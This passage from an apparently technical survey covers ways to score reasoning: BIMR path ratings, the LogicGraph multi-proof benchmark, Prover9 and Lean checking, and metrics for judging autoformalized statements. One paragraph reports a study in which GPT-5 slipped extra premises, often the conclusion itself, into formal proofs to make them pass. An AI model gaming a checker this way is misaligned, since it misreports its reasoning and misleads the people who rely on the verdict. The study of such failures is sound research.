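The low scores don't show that most of the reasoning is wrong, because a valid step that isn't in the chosen reference still lowers precision. The models' outputs also average about 445 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the reference traces average about 6,800, so a short but sound explanation could omit most of a reference. Retrieval can also cause errors, because the three most similar references may not include the one that GPT-6-Luna would have scored highest.

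Wu and colleagues reduce the effect of which references the program retrieves by scoring *critical steps*, the steps that appear in every reference for a case. The models got between 17.7% and 27.4% of these right. The score still penalizes a model for leaving a step unstated.

### Scoring paths that nobody has seen

*Link prediction* fills in missing facts in a knowledge graph, such as which instrument Sheryl Crow plays. Some systems support an answer with a path of known facts: her occupation is guitarist, and guitarists use guitars. A large graph has too many paths for people to judge each one.

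Lv, Cao and colleagues developed BIMR in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (2021) to test whether such paths are reasonable, prompted by cases like that of the actor Chuck Connors. A system correctly predicted that he died of natural causes, but its path went through the city where he was born and died. The path leads to the right answer only because natural causes are the most common manner of death in the graph.

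Lv and colleagues found about 16 million paths of up to three edges that could explain the facts in their test set. They then replaced the people and things in each path with variables, which reduced the paths to 96,019 rules. The path about Sheryl Crow becomes:

instrument(X, Y) ← occupation(X, A) ∧ uses(A, Y)

Annotators rated up to ten real paths for each rule as reasonable (1), partly reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). The rule's score is the average, and any other path that follows the rule gets the same score. To save work, they annotated only the 15,458 rules that passed a rule-mining program's reliability threshold, which cover about nine-tenths of the paths. All other rules got a fixed score of 0.005 or 0.069, based on samples. The annotators still had to rate 102,694 paths.

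BIMR has three measures:

path recall = test facts for which the system finds a path / all test facts

local interpretability = average score of the system's top-ranked path, over the facts for which it finds one

global interpretability = path recall × local interpretability

A system needs only one reasonable path for each fact and gets no extra credit for a second. The table shows results for four of the systems, and its last row shows the highest scores that the graph allows.

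| System | Path recall | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| RuleGuider | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| MINERVA | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| NeuralLP | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| Best available path for every fact | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

Local interpretability can mislead. NeuralLP's paths are usually reasonable, but it finds one for only a tenth of the facts. AnyBURL, which mines rules from the graph, did best overall. RuleGuider did best among the systems that search for a path directly, but its global score is 51.7% below the highest possible score of 63.4. The maximum is that low because the graph has no good explanation for some facts, such as many causes of death.

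Path recall is a lenient measure because it counts any path to the known correct answer, even if the system ranks a different answer first. AnyBURL found a path to the correct answer for 98.9% of the facts but ranked that answer first for only 45.9%, so many of the scored paths support answers that the system would not have given.

To check the rule scores, Lv and colleagues had people directly rate 300 paths from each system. The global scores from these ratings differed from BIMR's by only 1.8 points on average, but the score of AMIE+, another rule-mining system, fell from 32.4 to 26.5, which would move it from second place to seventh among the 14 systems tested. BIMR is therefore a good guide to how reasonable these systems' paths are overall, but it doesn't reliably rank systems with similar scores.

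Using BIMR on a different graph would require new annotations. Lv and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a rule-mining program's confidence in each rule in place of human ratings. The resulting global scores were off by 11.8 to 18.5 points on average, depending on the program.

### Evaluating other explanations of predicted links

BIMR scores only paths, but other methods explain a predicted link with single facts, rules or subgraphs. Balbi, Bindt and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Framework for Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations in Link Prediction*, report that researchers test these methods with different protocols, which makes the results hard to compare. Of the properties that a program could measure without human judges, they consider only three generally applicable:

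- *faithfulness*, which they test by removing the facts in the explanation and checking whether the prediction disappears;
- *completeness*, the share of the actual reason that the explanation covers, which requires a known correct explanation;
- *expressiveness*, the level of detail, for which they know of no robust metric.

Balbi and colleagues propose a formal vocabulary that records which measures suit which explanations, so that a program could choose and run the right tests. They have demonstrated it with only one evaluation method. The vocabulary would make existing measures easier to find and compare, but it wouldn't settle which ones to trust. *GRainsaCK* (2025) offers a more practical tool, a software library for running such comparisons, because existing benchmarking libraries don't cover explanations of predicted links.

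*RAW-Explainer* proposes a test that needs no reference. Each method may return only a fixed number of edges. The prediction model receives only those edges, and the score depends on how highly the model ranks the correct answer. Repeating the test with different limits shows whether the ranking of the methods is stable. However, the model may behave unpredictably on graphs much smaller than the ones it trained on.

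This test measures whether an explanation contains enough information for the model to make its prediction, while BIMR measures whether the explanation makes sense to people. The path about Chuck Connors could score well on this test, since natural causes are a safe guess, but it should score close to 0 on BIMR.

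## LogicGraph and proofs checked by a solver

A list of reference proofs can leave out a valid one. If the steps of a proof can be put into formal logic, a program can check them directly, even if the proof doesn't resemble any on the list. The hard part is then translating the steps accurately, because the program checks only the formulas, not the sentences they came from.

### Parsing written steps into logic

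*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) used this approach on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial true-or-false questions about categories. One question states that Fae is a cat, along with rules such as "Each cat is a carnivore" and "Every carnivore is not herbivorous", and asks whether Fae is not herbivorous. A small grammar generates all the sentences, so a program can use the same grammar to turn each sentence of a model's answer back into a formula. Sentences that the program can't parse count as wrong.

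The program then classifies each step in three ways:

- *Validity.* A step is strictly valid if it follows by the one rule that the reference proofs use, as when "Cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" give "Fae is a carnivore". It is broadly valid if it needs a further rule, such as chaining "Cats are carnivores" and "Carnivores are mammals" into "Cats are mammals". Any other step is invalid.
- *Atomicity.* An atomic step applies a rule exactly once. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" skips a step.
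- *Utility.* A step is misleading if it starts from statements in the reference proof but leads away from it. "Fae is a mammal" is true but doesn't help to show what Fae eats.

A proof is correct if a path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. The strictest version of the score accepts only atomic, strictly valid steps that stay on the reference proof. The most lenient version also accepts skipped steps and the additional rule, so a proof can differ from the reference and still count. The proof can also contain an invalid step, as long as the path doesn't include that step.

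Saparov and He ran 48 experiments with GPT-3 models, on 400 questions each. The share of correct answers followed the lenient score most closely, so they concluded that the lenient score was the best measure of reasoning. This is weak support, since a model can guess correctly on true-or-false questions half the time, and the point of scoring proofs was to avoid relying on answers.

LogicGraph's error analysis is more useful. In the largest model's failed proofs, the first step that departed from the reference was usually valid but unhelpful. A checker that tested only whether each step was valid would have missed the problem.

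PrOntoQA's parser works only on sentences from a tiny grammar, so PrOntoQA did not test its method on more varied language. It also did not test whether its method could handle a correct proof from different premises, because each question has only one proof by design.

### Problems built backwards from the conclusion

The 900 problems in *LogicGraph*, which appeared in February 2026, have between 2 and 19 proofs each. To know all the proofs in advance, the researchers generate the logic first and the text afterwards:

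1. A program picks a conclusion and one of seven basic argument forms that could lead to it. To reach Q, for example, it might create the premises "if P then Q" and P.
2. It treats the new premises as conclusions and expands them in the same way until the chain is long enough.
3. It returns to an intermediate conclusion and builds another derivation of it. New premises get new symbols unless the program shares them on purpose, which should prevent accidental proofs.
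4. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, picks a setting such as a research project, replaces the symbols with facts about it, and writes them out in English.
5. Prover9, a program that searches for proofs in formal logic, checks that every step follows, that the conclusion can be reached, and that the premises don't contradict one another.

The last step doesn't check for proofs beyond the planned ones, so the list is complete only if the symbols stay separate, including when the language model turns them into facts. The symbols do stay separate in the paper's worked example, which is about a study of drought-resistant wheat. If you assume that the team doesn't complete the study and trace the consequences, you reach a contradiction by exactly the four listed routes. A proof missing from the list would also do less harm here than in EntailmentBank, because the solver would still accept it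 as valid and the model being tested would only miss the credit for finding it.

### Minimal support in the vault example

*LogicGraph* identifies each proof by its minimal support. For a set of premises S and a conclusion G, the definition is:

S ⊢ G, and S′ ⊬ G for every S′ ⊊ S

The paper illustrates this with seven premises and the conclusion that Emma can enter a vault. The premises could read as follows:

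- P1: Emma knows the PIN.
- P2: Emma's fingerprint is on file.
- P3: Emma has a security escort.
- P4: Anyone who knows the PIN passes the identity check.
- P5: Anyone whose fingerprint is on file passes the identity check.
- P6: Anyone who passes the identity check can enter the vault.
- P7: Anyone with a security escort can enter the vault.

The PIN route is {P1, P4, P6}, the fingerprint route is {P2, P5, P6} and the escort route is {P3, P7}. Each is a minimal support, because the conclusion no longer follows if you remove any one premise. Adding P1 to the escort route leaves the argument valid, but the set is no longer minimal. Of the 128 subsets of the seven premises, 53 are enough to prove that Emma can enter, and only these three are minimal. If proofs didn't have to be minimal, a model could inflate its count by adding irrelevant premises to a proof it had already found.

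This requirement applies to the whole proof, whereas Liu and colleagues apply theirs to each step, so a proof can meet theirs but fail this one. Suppose a notice reads "It is Sunday and the library is closed". Someone could take "It is Sunday" from the notice and combine it with the rule that the library closes on Sundays to conclude that it is closed. Neither step uses more than it needs, but the rule was unnecessary because the notice alone was enough to reach the conclusion.

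The PIN and fingerprint routes both end with P6. *LogicGraph* groups related proofs like these into *families*. Its formal definition requires all proofs in a family to share the same set of inference steps, but two proofs in the wheat example count as one family even though they share only the last step.

### Checking a model's proofs

The prompt gives a model the facts, the rules and the conclusion, and asks for every distinct proof. The model has to list the premises behind each step. An evaluator then processes the answer in four stages:

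1. A language model separates the solutions and spells out references such as "Steps 1-3".
2. It translates each step into logic, with the cited premises as assumptions and the step's conclusion as the goal. The premises already have formulas from when the problem was built.
3. Prover9 checks whether each goal follows from its assumptions.
4. Prover9 checks whether the final conclusion follows from the original premises that the solution used.

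Prover9 rejected a step in one solution to the wheat problem from the model Qwen3-235B. The model cited the premises that the team does its fieldwork in spring or summer and that summer fieldwork leads to a completed study. It concluded that the team completes the study. The conclusion is true, but the step doesn't cover the case of spring fieldwork. A valid proof along these lines also needs the fact that the team has advanced sensors and the rule that spring fieldwork with those sensors leads to completion too.

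That solution fails both checks, but a proof can fail just one. If a model argued that Emma's escort gives her the PIN, and then cited P3 and P7 to let her in, the premises would be sufficient but the step about the PIN would be invalid.

The researchers measured how often the evaluator agreed with human experts and compared it with language model judges that could consult reference proofs.

| Evaluator | Needs reference proofs? | Agreement on steps (%) | Agreement on proofs (%) |
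|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | Yes | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, thinking mode | Yes | 87.2 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Yes | 86.1 | 83.9 |
| Prover9, with Gemini 2.5 Flash translating | No | 97.6 | 94.9 |
| Prover9, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translating | No | 98.8 | 95.2 |

The first and last rows use the same language model, so the gain of about 24 points on whole proofs can't come from a better model. Judges tended to fill in gaps. In one case they accepted a solution that left out the rule linking two facts to its conclusion, presumably because the conclusion was plausible. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp also rejected a valid step that combined several inferences.

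The people the paper calls experts were four graduate students who also co-authored it, and the paper doesn't report how many proofs they judged. Agreement is probably lower on long proofs, because errors on single steps add up. If the errors were independent, 98.8% agreement per step would mean about 85% agreement on a 13-step proof like one in the paper's examples.

### Scoring one set of answers

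The main scores are:

success rate = problems with at least one valid proof / all problems

precision = valid solutions / all solutions the model gave

solution recall = listed proofs that the model found / all listed proofs

family recall = families in which the model found a proof / all families

originality = sum, over the proofs the model found, of 1 / (number of models that found it)

The paper calls solution recall "diversity" and family recall "versatility". It also reports how often a model finds a proof of the shortest possible length.

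For the wheat problem, Gemini 3 Pro found three of the four listed proofs, so solution recall is 3/4. The problem counts as a success because at least one solution was valid, and precision is 100% because all of them were. The three proofs cover all three families, so family recall is 3/3. Four models found the first of these proofs, three the second and two the third, so originality is 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 ≈ 1.08. The paper gives the same three terms but prints their sum as 1.58.

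The table shows the scores of all four models on this problem. It corrects that sum and the solution recall of Qwen3-235B, which the paper prints as 1/4 although the model found two proofs.

| Model | Precision (%) | Solution recall (%) | Family recall (%) | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 75 | 100 | 1.08 |
| o3 | 100 | 25 | 33 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33 | 50 | 67 | 0.58 |
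| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.08 |

All four count as successes. The model o3 gave several solutions, but they were all versions of the same proof, and precision doesn't penalize repetition. Qwen3-235B found more proofs than o3 but also gave four invalid solutions.

Originality is hard to interpret because it depends on which other models took the test. If a fifth model found the one proof that only Qwen3-235B Thinking had found, Qwen's originality would fall from 2.08 to 1.58 without any change in its answers. A rare proof isn't necessarily good either, since it may be rare because it is long and roundabout.

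### One proof is easier than all of them

The best model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, solved 96% of the problems but found only 60% of the listed proofs. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Precision (%) | Solution recall (%) | Solution recall, 8 or more proofs (%) | Family recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.1 | 90.1 | 59.6 | 48.5 | 79.4 |
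| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91.2 | 76.9 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 73.4 | 51.1 | 39.5 | 69.1 |
| o3 | 58.3 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 10.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 36.1 | 12.9 | 7.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6 | 13.9 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6 | 9.7 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 10.0 |

The scores measure different abilities. Qwen3-235B Thinking solved more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro but found a smaller share of the proofs. Family recall is higher than solution recall for every model, so models often find a general strategy without finding all its variants.

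*LogicGraph* concludes that models commit early to one route and fail to explore others. This is a reasonable reading of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's results, since 90% of its solutions were valid but it still missed many proofs. The conclusion is less convincing for GPT-5.1, because fewer than a tenth of its solutions were valid. Its low recall may come from failed attempts at other routes rather than a lack of attempts.

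Gemini 3 Pro Preview's recall fell from 70% on problems with two to four proofs to 48% on those with eight or more, but it found more proofs per problem in the second group. It found at most 2.8 proofs per problem in the first group and at least 3.9 in the second.

All these models date from 2025. Wu and colleagues tested some later models on HOLogicBench, where the best of 16 configurations, GLM-5.3-Flash, answered 66% of the cases correctly. Their task requires one explanation rather than every proof, so the results don't show whether the gap in *LogicGraph* has closed. The study does confirm that a correct answer can hide faulty reasoning. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, checked 80 outputs with correct answers and found errors in the reasoning of 12.

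Wu and colleagues also tested reasoning without comparing proofs. They made two versions of each of 250 cases by changing one fact, so that the correct answer changed in one version and stayed the same in the other. When the correct answer changed, three model configurations failed to update between 13% and 24% of the answers they had originally got right. When it stayed the same, they changed their answer or gave none in 23% to 34% of cases. This test doesn't show which step went wrong, but it needs neither a list of proofs nor a translation of the model's explanation.

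### What can go wrong in translation

Even a perfectly reliable solver can approve a bad argument if the translation changes the argument's meaning. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts such errors into four kinds. The examples here illustrate them using the premise that anyone with an escort can enter the vault.

| Kind of error | Example of what the formulas state |
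|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Anyone who can enter the vault has an escort. |
| Fabrication | Emma has an escort, although no premise states this. |
| Omission | Anyone can enter the vault. |
| Contradiction | Emma has an escort, and Emma has no escort. |

A contradiction is especially damaging because any conclusion follows from it in classical logic.

Some translation errors make a sound argument fail. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a translator that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another. A solver treats these as unrelated, so it can't connect two premises that any reader would connect. These errors unfairly lower a model's score, but they are relatively easy to notice because a proof that should work doesn't.

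Errors that make a bad argument pass are harder to find. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate and prove 303 logic problems, using Lean to check the proofs. When the models did both tasks in one go, they showed no sign of systematically distorting the translation to make a proof succeed. But when the researchers held the translation fixed and then asked for the proof, GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of the 105 cases analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages exposed these additions. DeepSeek-R1 made its errors when translating the premises, so its two stages agreed and a language model acting as judge didn't detect the problem.

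*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared 950 translations by language models, all of which produced the expected solver result, with reference translations. In 260 of them, or 27%, the formulas were not logically equivalent to the reference. Some of these may still be defensible readings of the text, since a reference translation can be incomplete. But the solver's result could not be used to identify the wrong ones, because good and bad translations both produced the expected result.

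Their remedy is a trained model that takes the problem and the formulas together as input. Given one equivalent and one non-equivalent translation, it scores the equivalent one higher about 96% of the time. Translating the formulas back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original scored about 58% on a related test set, little better than chance.

*LogicGraph* avoids part of this risk because the premises already have formulas. The translator only has to convert each step's conclusion and pick out the premises that the step cites, so it can invent less. It could still fill a gap in the model's reasoning. If a model argued from P1 and P6 alone that Emma can enter the vault, a translator might add P4, the missing link between the PIN and the identity check, and Prover9 would verify the repaired step.

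*FaithformBench* (2026) therefore argues that a faithful translation of an invalid step must also be invalid. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) set a similar requirement for their system, which checks students' mathematical proofs. If the translator silently repaired a flawed argument, students couldn't tell whether the system had understood and verified their reasoning. The translator would also be least reliable on invalid steps, which are the ones the checker most needs to catch.

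The 98.8% agreement on steps suggests that such errors are uncommon in *LogicGraph*, but its problems are unusually easy to translate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote the English sentences from formulas, and the same model turns the answers back into formulas in the main experiments. Models must also follow a fixed template with numbered premises. Ordinary explanations leave premises unstated and use words loosely, so the same evaluator would probably do worse on them.

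Another solution is to remove translation. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) ask models to write proofs in a simple formal notation that a short prompt can explain. A program accepts any valid proof. It also tolerates small slips in notation and reports the first substantive error, so a missing bracket isn't counted as bad reasoning. On one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. However, the explanation is no longer in ordinary language, so readers have to learn the notation to follow it.

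### When two proofs count as one

*LogicGraph* identifies proofs by their premises, so two different arguments from the same premises count as one. This is an advantage in cases like the moon question in EntailmentBank, where a proof got full marks or none depending on whether it combined three facts in one step or two. Under *LogicGraph*, both versions would be valid and would count as the same proof.

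But the rule also ignores differences that can matter to a reader. A proof by contradiction may use the same premises as a direct proof but be much harder to follow, or reveal something the direct proof doesn't. Solution recall can't distinguish a model that offers both proofs from a model that offers only one.

The artificial problems also limit the results. One of the four proofs in the wheat example depends on two rules with the same condition, that denying an extension doesn't lead the team to appeal. Under the first rule, the team then accepts the ruling, and under the second, it doesn't. Together the rules validly imply that denying an extension does lead to an appeal. But most readers of a real handbook would assume that one of the rules was a mistake, so a model that failed to use them might still reason well about real handbooks.

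*LogicGraph* also overstates its difference from earlier datasets. Its comparison table lists one proof per question for RuleTaker and ProofWriter, but Saha and colleagues found several proofs for up to 13% of the questions in their RuleTaker data. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) supplied every possible proof for each provable answer in versions of the same data, and some questions had more than 3,000. *LogicGraph* does differ in that every problem has at least two proofs, the proofs are longer on average, and general-purpose language models have to find them.

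### Does a good explanation need every proof?

As in the library puzzle, one proof is enough to explain the answer, and the escort route alone shows that Emma can enter the vault. Similarly, when a question had several proofs, Tafjord and colleagues trained their system on one of the shortest.

A security manager who wants to keep Emma out needs to know all three routes. The smallest change that blocks them all is to remove P6 and either P3 or P7. Having several proofs also helps when a premise is in doubt, because the conclusion may still follow without it.

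Even in these cases, a complete list isn't always the best format. A person couldn't read 3,000 proofs but might read one from each family and ask for the variants when they matter. Family recall fits this use better than solution recall, although it depends on how the designers define a family.

Solution recall is better evidence of how well a model searches than of how well it explains. *LogicGraph* gives the model the conclusion and asks for every proof of it, so the model has no decision of its own to explain. Even if the model had reached the conclusion itself, a full list of valid proofs wouldn't show which one, if any, it had used.

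## Machine-checked proofs and what the checker leaves open

Mathematicians can avoid translating a proof afterwards by writing it for a *proof assistant*, a program that reads definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every step. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a rule works like a function. "The library closes on Sundays" takes a proof that today is Sunday and returns a proof that the library is closed. If the four premises of the library puzzle have the names *sunday*, *closesOnSundays*, *holiday* and *closesOnHolidays*, Lean treats three attempted proofs as follows:

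| Proof | Result |
|---|---|
| closesOnSundays(sunday) | Accepted |
| closesOnHolidays(holiday) | Accepted |
| closesOnHolidays(sunday) | Rejected, because the rule needs a proof that today is a holiday |

Longer proofs nest such functions inside one another. People and language models usually write *tactics*, commands such as "simplify" or "search the library", which Lean expands into a full proof. A small core program, the *kernel*, then checks the result. Prover9 has to work out whether a step in LogicGraph follows, but the kernel only checks details that the proof supplies. The kernel needs no reference proof, so it also accepts valid proofs that no annotator thought of.

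Machine checking now works on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about five months.

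Nobody has to read the whole proof to trust the result. According to the Anthropic technical report, the only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A program confirmed that this line matches Mathlib's own version, and the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. But the checker is software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that made a bogus short proof of the same theorem appear verified.

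Fermat's theorem is also an easy case, because its statement needs only whole numbers and powers. Many research theorems depend on long chains of definitions, and an error in any of them could change the theorem's meaning.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

*Autoformalization* is the translation of informal mathematics into a formal language. A system that writes both the statement and the proof can prove the wrong theorem. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 178 advanced problems. Lean accepted the best system's output for 61.8% of the problems, but the system passed the benchmark's test of meaning on only 11.2% of the problems.

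If a correct formal statement already exists, one option is to test *mutual provability*, meaning whether the new statement and this reference imply each other. BEq+, a program from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), searches for both proofs. The flaw is that any two proven statements imply each other. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. In Lean, one can prove that each implies the other by proving the conclusion directly, without using the assumption.

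BEq+ accepted between 94% and 96% of 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements, depending on the prover. Yu and colleagues chose these pairs to expose the flaw, which is much rarer in ordinary data. Among 2,236 pairs that annotators had labeled as different, BEq+ accepted 2 with its standard search and 16 with a language model writing the proofs. A better prover therefore leads to more wrong acceptances, but it also helps BEq+ recognize more of the pairs that do match, 69% with the language model compared with 61% without it.

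Two recent proposals for fixing this disagree about which statements are equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) requires a chain of permitted steps from each statement to the other. The only permitted steps are rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or "if and only if" theorem from the library, changing variables, and weakening the statement, for example by dropping part of its conclusion. Yu and colleagues instead compare assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions. *SemantEq* treats "if n² is odd, then n is odd" and "if n is not odd, then n² is not odd" as equivalent because one is a logical rearrangement of the other, but Yu and colleagues' method doesn't, because the assumption and the conclusion have changed places.

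BEq+ accepted 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs, and the search program built by Li and colleagues accepted none. The 100 pairs included every known false acceptance by BEq+ on the test data. On a standard test set, Li and colleagues' program accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and BEq+ accepted 61.8%. These percentages use labels that Li and colleagues revised, changing 102 pairs from equivalent to non-equivalent. Of those pairs, 88 were reviewed because Li and colleagues' own programs had not accepted them, which tends to favor the programs. With the original labels, the figures are 51.4% and 48.8%, so the ranking is the same but both programs miss about half of the equivalent pairs.

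People disagree about equivalence too. Yu and colleagues reviewed 1,127 pairs that the original annotators had labeled equivalent and rejected the label for 340 of them. Reference statements can also be wrong. Han and colleagues excluded 31% of the problems in ProofNet, a popular collection of undergraduate mathematics, because their reference statements had known faults.

#### Comparing formulas as trees

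A second kind of metric turns each formula into a tree, with operations such as + above the things they apply to, and computes an edit distance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, convert this distance into a similarity:

similarity = 1 − distance / number of nodes in the larger tree

The trees for x + y and y + x have three nodes each and differ in two labels, so plain tree edit distance gives a similarity of 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33. Changing x + y to x − y takes only one edit, which gives 0.67. The metric therefore scores a formula with a different meaning higher than an equivalent one. GTED also allows variable renaming, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it still penalizes swapping operands in this way.

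The follow-up, *ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), uses Lean to rewrite the two statements into closer forms before measuring the distance between them. Its results matched expert labels for 70.2% of 831 pairs from one collection and 67.3% of 416 from another. But it can give partial credit to a nearly correct statement, which a failed proof search can't do.

#### Asking a language model

A model can compare the formal statement with the original sentence without a reference, but it can miss small changes. Yu and colleagues made 50 pairs in which a minor edit alters the meaning, such as replacing "group" with "commutative group". A model-based judge called LeanScorer accepted 42% of the altered statements.

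Judges can also be too strict. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) requires both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to give a statement at least 9 out of 10. When GPT-5.2 alone graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54. A more careful review by two other models with access to Lean classified only 4 of these as translation errors. One reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the translators, so the review may have been lenient. Still, the pattern makes sense, because as translators improve, a larger share of the rejections will be the judge's mistakes.

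#### Agreement with experts

Agreement figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, so the last column of the table shows how well a trivial rule would have done on the same outputs.

| Method | Outputs | Agreement with experts (%) | Trivial rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree edit distance (GTED) | 205 translations of competition problems | 70.7 | 59.5, accepting everything |
| Mutual provability (BEq, an earlier version of BEq+) | The same 205 | 67.8 | 59.5, accepting everything |
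| Mutual provability (BEq+) | Han and colleagues | 80.6 | 82.2, rejecting everything |
| Three model judges, nine votes | Han and colleagues | 78.5 | 82.2, rejecting everything |
| SA-Pass | Han and colleagues | 98.8 | 82.2, rejecting everything |
| Two model judges | 59 outputs, Zhang and colleagues | 91.5 | 89.8, accepting whatever Lean accepts |

The two judges in the last row agreed with the human majority on 54 outputs (91.5%). Accepting every output that Lean accepts would have matched the majority on 53, so the judges' score is weak evidence that they can tell good translations from bad ones. On the harder problems used by Han and colleagues, both BEq+ and the model judges did worse than rejecting everything, and the judges recognized only 9% of the faithful statements.

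SA-Pass did far better than any other method in the table. For each problem, a model drafts several smaller statements that together are equivalent to the intended theorem, and experts review the drafts. If the theorem says that A implies both B and C, the smaller statements could be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A translation has to imply each smaller statement, so it can't leave out C. The smaller statements together also have to imply the translation, so it can't add a conclusion D.

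SA-Pass still tests only logical equivalence, so in principle it has the same flaw as BEq+. It probably avoids this in practice because its checks are mostly short proofs written in advance, which leave little room to prove an unrelated theorem from scratch. Preparing a problem takes about ten minutes on average and requires a reference statement, so SA-Pass suits benchmarks better than newly written theorems.

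### When are two proofs the same?

A checker that accepts every valid proof doesn't show whether two accepted proofs are different, so counting the proofs a system has found requires another way to tell them apart. This question is older than computers. David Hilbert presented a list of open problems in mathematics in 1900, and almost a century later the historian Rüdiger Thiele found a 24th problem in Hilbert's notebooks. In it, Hilbert asked for "criteria of simplicity, or proof of the greatest simplicity of certain proofs".

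*Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) points out that Hilbert's note also poses a problem about whether two proofs are the same, separate from the question of simplicity. Given two proofs of a theorem, Hilbert wanted mathematicians to keep going until they could derive each from the other, or until it was clear which conditions and aids each proof used.

*Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* describes two easy ways to decide whether two proofs are the same. One counts them as the same if they prove the same formula, and the other only if they are identical symbol for symbol. Neither is useful for comparing arguments. Lean adopts the first, which is convenient for checking, and its kernel treats any two proofs of a statement as equal.

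#### Two proposals from logic

Došen's *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality* compares two more serious proposals, which logicians made around 1970. The first, by Dag Prawitz, is *identity by normalization*. A proof can contain a detour, such as combining two facts into "A and B" and then immediately taking A back out. Removing every detour gives the proof's *normal form*, and two proofs are the same if they have the same normal form.

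The second, by Joachim Lambek, is *identity by generality*. You keep the steps of a proof but make its statement as general as those steps allow, by giving different names to letters that don't have to match. Two proofs are the same if this produces the same general statement for both.

The proposals often agree. For example, you can conclude p from "p and p" by taking either the first half or the second. *Generality of Proofs and its Brauerian Representation* notes that both proposals treat these as different proofs.

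They disagree about another short theorem, "if p implies p, then p implies p". Call the first assumption f, which turns any proof of p into a proof of p, and the second x, which is a proof of p. You can prove p by using x directly or by applying f to x any number of times.

| Proof of p | Most general statement that the same steps prove |
|---|---|
| x | If a implies b, then c implies c |
| f(x) | If a implies b, then a implies b |
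| f(f(x)) | If a implies a, then a implies a |
| f(f(f(x))) | If a implies a, then a implies a |

The third proof feeds the result of f back into f, so a and b must be the same letter. Further applications of f add no constraints, so identity by generality gives three distinct proofs. Identity by normalization gives infinitely many, because none contains a detour in Prawitz's sense and no two have the same normal form. The minimal-support rule in LogicGraph would give only one, since x alone proves p.

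#### Objections to both

Normalization ignores how much work a proof takes. A proof that establishes a lemma once and uses it ten times can have the same normal form as one that repeats the whole argument ten times, although a reader would much prefer the first. The proposal also works badly for classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, which allows proof by contradiction. In classical logic, removing detours in a different order can give a different result, and treating all the results as the same proof merges too many arguments.

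Comparing proofs by generality can also merge proofs that should stay distinct. In the table, applying f twice and applying it a thousand times count as the same proof under this criterion. Došen finds it plausible that a proof keeps its generality however you write it, but less clear that two proofs with the same generality must be the same. He still considers this proposal the more promising one for classical logic. Lambek concluded that his own early attempts to define generality precisely were faulty.

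For real proofs, normalization can also be too strict. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares 19 Lean proofs of three theorems, and differently written versions of the same argument never have the same normal form. One cause is that the versions differ in level of detail. In a simpler system than Lean, Nikolaou wrote two versions of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, one of which splits a step into smaller ones. Their normal forms have 78 and 121 nodes.

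#### Measuring distance instead

Nikolaou proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a distance, which fits another line in Hilbert's note. As quoted in *Proof identity for mere mortals* (2014), Hilbert wanted mathematicians to investigate the area between two routes. Nikolaou tested 19 measures on proofs about primes:

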